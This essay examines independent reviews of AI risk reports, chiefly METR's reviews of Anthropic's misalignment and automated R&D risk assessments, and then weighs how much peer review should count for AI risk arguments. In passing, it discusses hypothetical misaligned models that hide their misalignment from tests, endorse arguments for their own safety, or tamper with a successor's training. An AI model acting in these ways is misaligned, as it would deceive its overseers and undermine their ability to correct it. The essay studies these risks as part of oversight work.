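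The miscounted answer made the result look more favourable to Anthropic, and people tend to check convenient results less carefully. One such mistake doesn't show that Anthropic was trying to mislead anyone. A reader with only Anthropic's summary couldn't have found the mistake.

METR wrote that with only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields.

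The risk could be low even though Anthropic's survey was a poor way of finding out, just as a broken thermometer that always reads 37°C gives the right answer for a healthy patient.

Likelihood ratios show how the two findings fit together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a survey like this has a 95% chance of producing only "no" answers if the model can't automate research, and a 60% chance if it can. The ratio is about 1.6, so a reader who starts at 50% goes up to 61%. Suppose also that direct tests have a 90% chance of giving a reassuring result if the model can't automate research, and a 10% chance if it can. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the same reader reaches 93% and agrees with the company, mostly because of the tests.

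An inadequate case for a true conclusion is still a problem, because the company will probably use the same method again. If staff would give much the same answers about a more capable model, the survey will be reassuring about that model too, even though the conclusion may then be false. METR therefore recommended a larger sample, more finely graded answers, different framing and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

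METR updated its review to cover changes Anthropic planned to make to the public report, but still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Even with one count corrected, the survey had too few respondents and its question was too coarse.

A journal would probably have sent such a paper back or rejected it, and a reader who heard only about the rejection might have concluded that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. METR avoided that misreading by judging the conclusion separately from the argument for it.

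### October 2026: "far from adequate"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was much longer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, says it ran to 186 pages and that Anthropic had raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic divided the argument into eight main claims. One was that severe misalignment affecting nearly everything a model does, and which Anthropic hadn't noticed, was "very unlikely". Four weaker claims supported it:

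- Experience with earlier Claude models made such misalignment unlikely.
- Experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment made it somewhat unlikely.
- The way Anthropic had trained these particular models made it somewhat unlikely.
- Tests of the models' behaviour made it unlikely.

Unlike the layers of the black-hole argument, at least two of these reasons seem to share a weakness. If Claude models can hide misalignment from Anthropic's tests, both the latest results and the company's impression that earlier models were fine could be wrong.

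The report also includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. This review may have been useful for finding mistakes, which AI models are now good at. But Claude's approval would be poor evidence that it is safe, because a misaligned model would have a reason to approve an argument for its own safety.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also took a less favourable view of Anthropic's safeguards because of some examples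 that the company had left out of the public version.

In its review of Opus 4 a year earlier, METR had relied partly on the model's limited abilities. This reason gets weaker as models improve, and a successor capable enough to do much harm needs a different argument.

The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text, but it did neither. METR made some small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all of its conclusions.

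A company's veto over publication can matter even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer may soften a criticism to keep the whole review from being blocked. Readers also see only the reviews that the company allows. This review suggests that Anthropic will allow quite harsh criticism of its reasoning to be published, but it doesn't show what would have happened if METR had concluded that the risk was high.

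### November 2026: more access and more redactions

METR returned to the subject of automated research in November, after far more work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, finishing on October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. At 40 hours a week, they worked about 1,100 hours, more than 180 times what three reviewers spend on a NeurIPS paper at two hours each.

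In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&amp;D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it "plausible" that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible because models should cross an early warning threshold well before the risk of catastrophe becomes high. The threshold is useful, however, only if Anthropic notices that its models have crossed it.

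Much of the disagreement was about whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

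METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". As with DeepSeek's benchmark scores, the public statement could be accurate and still give the wrong impression, because someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily think the figure was 1.3.

The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how fast Anthropic's models were improving. This is a slightly different question, because a company can also improve its models faster by buying more computers. METR's best guess was that the models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

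Both numbers are uncertain. Bot Mutiny lists the main estimates of how much faster the models were improving:

| Method | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's combined benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 |

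METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's index may have understated its earlier scores, or other companies may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Readers couldn't see much of the detailed evidence needed to choose between them.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both documents. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended much on the redacted material. METR reports that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

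Anthropic said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This could be a good reason, because if the redacted pages explain how Anthropic speeds up its research, publishing them might increase the risk that METR was studying. But a company that cared only about staying ahead of its competitors would redact the same pages, so readers can't infer Anthropic's motive from the redactions.

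Readers also can't easily judge whether METR interpreted the evidence well. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. A second opinion would be most useful to readers in a case like this, but only people with similar access could give one.

### Working inside the company

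METR will probably see more of Anthropic's internal information in future. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes an arrangement that Anthropic announced on October 15. Six METR staff members get company hardware, workspace and almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

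Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this material and publish reasoned conclusions instead. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models, argues for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before its release. By then, a misaligned model might already have done damage inside the company, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, which nobody can examine by questioning a model. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator,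 but the argument doesn't depend on who does the evaluating.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has come too early. Accountants can check a company's accounts against settled rules, but evaluators have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Even good benchmark results may only show that the model learned in training to do well on the benchmark. If evaluators reach their verdicts in private, other researchers can't argue with their methods, and standards will be harder to develop.

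In its November review, METR learned details that were not in the public report, such as how close Anthropic's private estimate was to two. But the more a verdict depends on redacted evidence, the less anyone else can check it.

### How the reviews did on the five conditions

The previous section's conditions for a useful review were competence, access, independence, time and authority. METR is clearly competent at testing AI models, although nobody has long experience of judging how fast AI is speeding up AI research. The reviews varied more in access, time and what METR could do about a problem:

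| Review | Access | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, sample data and answers to questions | Several rounds of drafts, but the models were already public | Advice only, but Anthropic fixed many of the problems |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report and other internal material, plus METR's own tests | About a month, with the model already public | Advice only, but Anthropic revised the report |
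| May 2026 | Some non-public material, plus METR's own tests | About three months after the report, with the model already public | Advice only, but Anthropic planned changes |
| October 2026 | Internal version of the report only | A fairly light review | Advice only, and Anthropic could veto publication |
| November 2026 | Private report, internal data and about 15 interviews | Eleven weeks | Advice only, and Anthropic could redact evidence |

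METR had its best access and the most time in November, but this was also when readers could see the least of the evidence behind the verdict. METR never had the power to stop Anthropic from using or releasing a model. Anthropic often acted on METR's advice anyway, but mostly by improving documents, which is easier than delaying a product.

In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes METR as an independent nonprofit with no financial relationship to the company. METR doesn't take cash from AI companies for its services, but it does accept free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Anthropic supplied some for the November assessment.

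The terms of METR's work can also differ between projects done only weeks apart. For a test of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary, let Anthropic review and edit it, and then approved the final text. For a pilot study of four AI companies earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve publication. A reader who knows only that "METR reviewed it" doesn't know which terms applied.

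### Is METR a real check?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) says in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not.

Gyges' most serious objection is that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that professional rules would disqualify an accountant with similar ties to a client.

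The financial ties are less direct. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the foundation that published the reviews of Carlsmith's report. Its main funders have invested in Anthropic, and it funded the organisation from which METR split off. METR has since received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits this is impossible to prove.

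Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the foundation, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked him in some of its early work. Bowman and colleagues also list him as one of four authors on the pilot report that METR reviewed in October 2025. An accounting firm with a connection like this would at least have to explain why it was acceptable.

Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. And Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. It could ask METR to leave for being difficult, which a bank can't do to its government supervisor.

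The free tokens are probably the weakest part of the case against METR, since METR used most of them to analyse data for the assessment. METR had also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably buy its own tokens and hire more people.

Social ties are harder to dismiss, because they could affect a reviewer who never thinks about money. The best evidence against a strong effect is METR's own writing. METR read closely enough to find one miscounted survey answer, while QinetiQ signed the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports. METR has also told Anthropic that one case was inadequate, that another was "far from adequate", and that the company may have crossed a warning threshold without saying so.

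But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion all five times. An honest reviewer would have done the same if the risk really was low each time, and so would a reviewer friendly with Anthropic who felt free to criticise its reasoning but not to call its products dangerous. The verdicts alone don't show which explanation is right, although the reasons METR gave, such as its own test results, make the first more believable.

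A practical argument also supports METR's approach. No law required Anthropic to give METR access, and a company is unlikely to share secrets with a reviewer it distrusts. METR may have had to choose between a review on Anthropic's terms and no review. By publishing those terms, METR at least lets readers discount the result.

Gyges makes a stronger case about authority. METR described its four-company pilot as "not designed to provide robust accountability", which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to bank supervisors. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new access and gave up its veto over METR's risk analysis. Those changes give METR more information and more freedom to publish, but still no power over what Anthropic does.

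### What rules could add

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog commentary on Anthropic's safety policy, notes that the company promises a risk report every three to six months but requires external review only "in certain circumstances". It asks why Anthropic would ever not want a review, since the reports aren't tied to model releases and a review wouldn't delay anything. Karnofsky answers that external reviews are high-stakes and still experimental.

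Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge is useful, but it can leave a company free to choose a friendly evaluator.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose the most serious risks, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already met the code's standards. They can also skip them if they search properly and can't find a qualified evaluator, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether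 the risk is acceptable.

The code's requirement mainly covers testing models, not criticising a company's argument. An outside tester could have confirmed that Opus 4.6 was bad at research without seeing the staff survey. METR's May review needed both testing and criticism, because the tests supported the conclusion, while reading the survey showed that Anthropic's argument for it was weak.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies more on disclosure. The largest developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply by stating that no outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a broadly similar approach. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent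 audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 also lets a company redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents it must publish, but the company has to describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years. This could help an investigator after an accident, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know today whether the redacted material supports the conclusion.

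In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed grading audits on a four-step scale of "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors examine a company's systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage and his colleagues recommend the lowest level as a starting point for all frontier developers and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

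Grades like these would help readers tell METR's reviews apart. The term "external review" currently covers both a light reading of one document, with a company veto, and eleven weeks of work inside the company. But a grade would show only how closely the auditors looked, not what they found, and even the highest grade wouldn't require a company to act. METR has never told Anthropic that the risk from its models was unacceptably high, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would publish that verdict in full or stop using the model.

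## How much peer-reviewed status should change a reader's mind

METR publishes its objections to Anthropic's reports along with its verdicts, but someone who finds an argument about AI risk in a philosophy journal or on a forum usually learns only whether it passed peer review. Philosophers and AI safety researchers disagree about how much weight that deserves.

### Defenders and doubters

David Thorstad, who gave Carlsmith's argument its lowest probability, thinks research on threats to humanity's survival suffers because so much of it never goes through anonymous expert review. A lot of this research comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and appears on blogs and forums. Commenters there are rarely specialists and can't make the author change anything. When a foundation commissions reviews, as Open Philanthropy did for Carlsmith, the reviews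 often aren't anonymous. Thorstad also cites studies of US health grants and economics papers showing that work reviewers rated highly was later cited more.

Highly cited papers can still be wrong. One researcher replied to Thorstad that the best objection to their paper came from a forum and Twitter, and that the journal's reviewers had missed it. This is only one case, but such cases should be unlikely if Thorstad's argument is right.

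A defender of peer review on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, called review at prestigious venues the best institution anyone has invented for finding the truth together. The defender argued that nearly every academic field has settled on peer review to separate true claims from false ones, and that a small group of clever people probably won't design something better from scratch. On this view, officials should rely only on reviewed work, but researchers should still investigate unreviewed claims that would matter if true and try to turn them into papers.

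This argument assumes that peer review spread because it finds the truth, but it also spread in large part because editors were overworked and Congress was suspicious. The defender also counts general relativity as peer-reviewed because the physicists who could understand it came to agree with it. The claim is much more plausible if peer review includes that kind of agreement, but a journal's acceptance of a paper doesn't certify that a whole field agrees with it.

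Other forum writers think peer review mostly protects status. One physicist recalled only one useful reviewer comment, about a typo in an equation, and thought the rest was gatekeeping. The physicist later became more hopeful that review could work if done well. An alignment researcher doubted that reviewing forum posts would help, because the reviewers would have to think more clearly than the authors. Someone replied that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the authors, even if they don't make fewer. The researcher accepted this but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much.

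Some evidence suggests that reviewers improve papers as well as deciding which ones gain status. Elton describes a 1994 study at a medical journal in which papers improved on 34 of 35 measures during review. The largest gains were in the discussion of limitations and implications. The measures mostly concern reporting, not whether the conclusions were true, but a conceptual argument is much harder to misread when its limits are clearly stated.

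### Publish first, review later

*Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (Heesen and Bright, 2021) argues for abolishing review before publication. Authors would post papers when they thought them ready and revise them in response to comments, and journals would later select the best. Parts of mathematics and physics already work roughly like this.

Heesen and Bright consider the likely effects of abolishing peer review one at a time, including how fast results spread, how researchers spend their time and how often anyone catches fraud. They find that current evidence favours abolition on some of these effects and neither option on the rest. If they are right, abolition comes out ahead however the effects are weighted.

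The weak point in Heesen and Bright's case for abolishing prepublication peer review is that they count some effects nobody has measured as neither benefits nor harms. One is the guarantee that review gives outsiders, such as journalists and officials, who can't judge a paper themselves. If that guarantee is valuable, losing it could outweigh several smaller benefits of abolition. Heesen and Bright admit that this uncertainty is considerable, but reply that almost anything can pass review somewhere and that people have used reviewed papers to mislead the public. They suggest that outsiders could instead rely on journals' later selections, which would reflect wider discussion.

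*Peer Review May Not Be Such a Bad Idea* (2022), a reply in the same journal, argues that Heesen and Bright overlook the burden of switching systems, some ways in which early review avoids bias, and the harm from having many more papers. *The dance of the naked emperors*, a post on the blog Experimental History, offers an answer to the last objection. It calls science a "strong-link problem", meaning that progress depends on the best papers, and says that readers learn to ignore the bad ones as they do junk mail.

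Elton worries more about bad papers. When researchers announced that a material called LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor, many labs dropped their work to test the claim, although experts had doubted it from the first day. Outsiders also can't ignore bad papers, because they can't recognise them.

### From three judges to a hundred and one

*Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (Arvan, Bright and Heesen, 2025) makes the more ambitious claim that an open crowd would judge papers better than a journal's few reviewers. It relies on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that there is a right answer, that the judges' chances of finding it are independent, and that on average each judge is right more than half the time.

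Suppose that each judge has a 60% chance of being right about whether a paper is sound. Three judges decide by majority vote, so at least two must be right:

- All three are right: 0.6³ = 21.6%
- Exactly two are right: 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%

If three judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because about 61 of them will be right on average and roughly ten more would have to err to make the majority wrong. If the judges are equally good at recognising sound and flawed papers, a majority of three is about 1.8 times as likely to approve a sound paper as a flawed one. For a majority of 101, this likelihood ratio is above 40.

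Few papers would get 101 reviews. Arvan and colleagues expect open review to produce more reviews per paper than journals do, partly because a review would stay public instead of disappearing when a journal rejects the paper. But going from three judges to five raises the figure only from 65% to 68%. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) similarly conclude that review panels are too small for the theorem's result about very large groups to matter in practice. In their simulations, adding reviewers often helped more than adding chairs who decide how much weight each reviewer gets.

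A crowd might also contain worse judges than the reviewers journals pick, though Arvan and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this. They cite an experiment in which psychologists resubmitted 12 published articles to the journals that had already published them. Nine went unrecognised, and the journals rejected eight of those, often for "serious methodological flaws".

This evidence also counts against the crowd, which would include many of the same people. If each judge is right only 51% of the time, a majority of 101 judges is right about 58% of the time, less often than a single judge who is right 60% of the time.

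### When the judges share an assumption

Judges can make the same mistake even if they never speak to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence, concepts and methods all make votes correlated. For example, twelve jurors who vote in secret may all believe a lying witness who seems honest.

Suppose the judges of an AI risk argument all start from the same background assumption. There is a 70% chance that it points them towards the right answer about the argument, in which case each is right 75% of the time. There is a 30% chance that it misleads them, and then each is right only 25% of the time. A single judge is still right 60% of the time overall:

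0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6

But a majority of three is now right 64% of the time, and a majority of 101 only 70%. The large crowd nearly always reaches the answer that the assumption favours, so it is right only when the assumption is helpful, and adding another thousand judges would make no difference. The likelihood ratio of the crowd's approval falls from above 40 to about 2.3.

Arvan and colleagues defend independence partly with evidence from prediction markets, where researchers bet on which experiments other teams will successfully repeat. Researchers who can see one another's bets predict at least as well as those who answer a survey alone, which suggests that seeing other people's opinions doesn't necessarily make a crowd's judgement worse. This evidence is less relevant to assumptions that everyone held from the start, and a prediction about whether AI systems will develop long-term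 goals over the next fifty years can't be checked by repeating an experiment.

Their better answer is that open review would bring in outsiders who don't share the specialists' assumptions. They suggest showing the experts' average score next to everyone's, as film review sites do with critics and audiences, so readers notice when the two differ. This would help if outsiders took part, but people who comment on an AI safety forum, like the Alignment Journal's volunteer reviewers, have mostly decided already that the subject is worth their time.

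*Crowd-sourced peer review* (Muller, 2025) describes a case in which larger crowds do worse. If established researchers favour work that agrees with their own, the chance that a revolutionary idea gets published tends to zero as the jury grows. The earlier calculation then gives the opposite result. If each judge has a 40% chance of approving a sound but unfashionable paper, a majority of three approves it 35% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2% of the time. In the system that Arvan and colleagues propose, the author could still post the paper, but it would get a low score and few people might read it.

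### What acceptance adds to a conceptual argument

A conceptual argument can fail because a step doesn't follow or because a premise is false, and reviewers are better placed to notice the first. Suppose an outsider thinks a new argument about AI risk has a 20% chance of being right throughout, a 40% chance of containing a faulty step, and a 40% chance of having good steps but a false premise. A journal then accepts it. In this invented example, reviewers catch many faulty steps but can't tell a false premise from a true one:

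| | Outsider's estimate before | Share the journal accepts | Outsider's estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good steps, true premises | 20% | 40% | 27% |
| Faulty step | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| Good steps, false premise | 40% | 40% | 53% |

Acceptance halves the chance of a faulty step. But it raises the outsider's confidence in the whole argument only from 20% to 27%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, because a false premise is now the most likely problem. The ratio would be higher if reviewers could recognise some false premises, and lower if the paper had already been submitted to several other journals.

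A reader who has worked through every step, read the main critics and found no faulty step has already done the checking that was the reviewers' main contribution. If this reader's estimate was 33% before hearing about the journal, it should stay close to 33% afterwards. Even a careful reader can miss something, so acceptance might add a percentage point or two. It shouldn't override a specific objection that the reader has checked and found convincing.

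Status therefore matters most to people who can't or won't read the argument, such as a minister with only ten minutes. The EA Forum defender has a point that such people need some rule for deciding what to take seriously. But a rise from 20% to 27% can't justify treating reviewed arguments as established and ignoring the others.

### Arguments that nobody submitted

An argument's lack of peer review is much weaker evidence against it than a rejection. Suppose only one in ten AI risk arguments is submitted to a journal, regardless of quality, and the journal accepts 40% of sound ones and 15% of flawed ones. Then 96% of sound arguments and 98.5% of flawed ones will not have passed peer review. A reader who gives an argument a 50% chance of being sound should lower that to 49% on learning only that it has not passed peer review.

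Thorstad could reply that authors choose whether to submit, and those with weak arguments have more reason to avoid expert review. If authors submit 30% of sound arguments and 10% of flawed ones, the reader's confidence in an unreviewed argument falls to 47%. The change is still small because most sound arguments are never submitted to a journal either. The absence of review would be stronger evidence of a flaw in a field where nearly everyone submits.

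The reason a paper hasn't passed peer review matters too. Its author may have no suitable venue, may not need publications for a career, or may want to avoid a year's delay. Being rejected by several suitable journals is different. The EA Forum defender advises against building a worldview on a claim that fails review after a serious attempt. That seems right if the reviewers objected to the reasoning and not just to the topic.

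### Both sides have passed peer review

The singularity hypothesis is the idea that self-improving AI systems will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they far surpass people. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, credits David Chalmers with publishing, in 2010, the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of it in a respected philosophy journal. Chalmers defended the hypothesis, but Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in the journal Philosophical Studies, finds that the balance of evidence is against it.

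Thorstad mainly objects to how much growth the hypothesis needs. In one model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Growth like this rarely lasts. In a well-known model from 1960, for example, the human population becomes infinite by 2026.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. Drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014, but the research needed for each improvement grew 18-fold.

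*Rebooting the Singularity*, a 2025 paper that Tom Davidson co-wrote, responds to this kind of criticism. It distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. It also includes a mathematical model of when very fast growth would occur.

Even if ideas are getting harder to find, AI progress could speed up or slow down. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes twice as much research as the last. If each doubling also lets AI systems do research three times as fast, the next doubling takes only two-thirds as long, and progress speeds up. If they can do it only one and a half times as fast, the next doubling takes a third longer, and progress slows down. Both sides can agree that ideas are getting harder to find and still disagree about which case is realistic.

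Thorstad's reviewers couldn't have settled in 2024 how much AI would speed up AI research. METR has since found that AI has probably helped Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast. That is evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but it doesn't show that the acceleration will continue through many more doublings, which is the claim Thorstad doubts most.

Journal standards also affect which arguments readers see. Davidson's co-author explained that they couldn't use arguments based on starting probabilities they had made up without published evidence, because they were writing for a journal. This is a sensible rule, but starting probabilities are a large part of the dispute. Thorstad's first argument is that the hypothesis is extraordinary, meaning that it has a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence. Readers who start from different probabilities can accept every published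 fact and still disagree.

Philosophers also disagree about catastrophe. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument that advanced AI could end in disaster passed review at AI Magazine, while Sharadin's doubts about a central step in such arguments passed review at Philosophical Studies. The journal Philosophy of AI has published both sides of a related debate. One contributor argued that people could survive very powerful AI by aligning it with human values. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) replied to that contributor and their other critics in *AI Survival Stories*, and they still expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with people's.

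If acceptance has the same likelihood ratio for a paper on each side of a question, the two effects cancel. A reader who starts with even odds on an intelligence explosion multiplies them by 1.5 for Chalmers's acceptance, divides them by 1.5 for Thorstad's, and is back at even odds. Counting papers doesn't help much, since people who find a question silly seldom write papers about it.

The reviews are still useful despite the disagreement. If reviewers removed the worst mistakes from both papers, the remaining dispute is probably about premises, so a reader can focus on those. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) similarly argues that prominent debates about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes history, not about the technology itself.

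Journals may also favour some premises over others. The philosophers Katzav and Vaesen, whose paper Daily Nous discusses in *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy*, argue that leading philosophy journals are biased towards mainstream analytic philosophy. Their case against this bias rests partly on philosophers' persistent disagreements. If nobody can show which approach is reliable, reviewers have little basis for favouring their own.

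### What to ask instead

A reader can learn more by asking who reviewed an argument, what they saw, what they objected to and what changed as a result.

Journals rarely name their reviewers, but published replies are signed. If an argument assumes that future AI systems will have long-term goals, a reply from someone who doubts this is more useful than approval from three reviewers who take it for granted. The reader can check whether the author has answered it.

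Reviewers of a conceptual argument can see all its reasoning on the page, but perhaps not the support for its premises. A 20-page article may take its most important premise from a 400-page book that no reviewer has read. The date of acceptance also matters. Philosophical Studies accepted Thorstad's paper in March 2024, so its reviewers couldn't consider anything AI systems have done since then.

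Objections to a paper are worth finding even after a journal has accepted it. In 2012 the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted about 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Other mathematicians publicly debated possible flaws in the work for years, and a journal accepted it in 2020. A reader who knew only about the acceptance would have missed the debate, which was more useful for judging the claimed proof.

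A reader can compare a paper's first preprint with the published version. If "AI will seek power" has become "AI will seek power if it has long-term goals and training doesn't remove them", somebody probably raised a good objection. A reader can compare versions of a forum post in the same way. If a specialist found a gap and the author rewrote the post to fix it, the post has had some of the benefit of peer review. An objection that few people read and the author never answered has done little to improve the argument.
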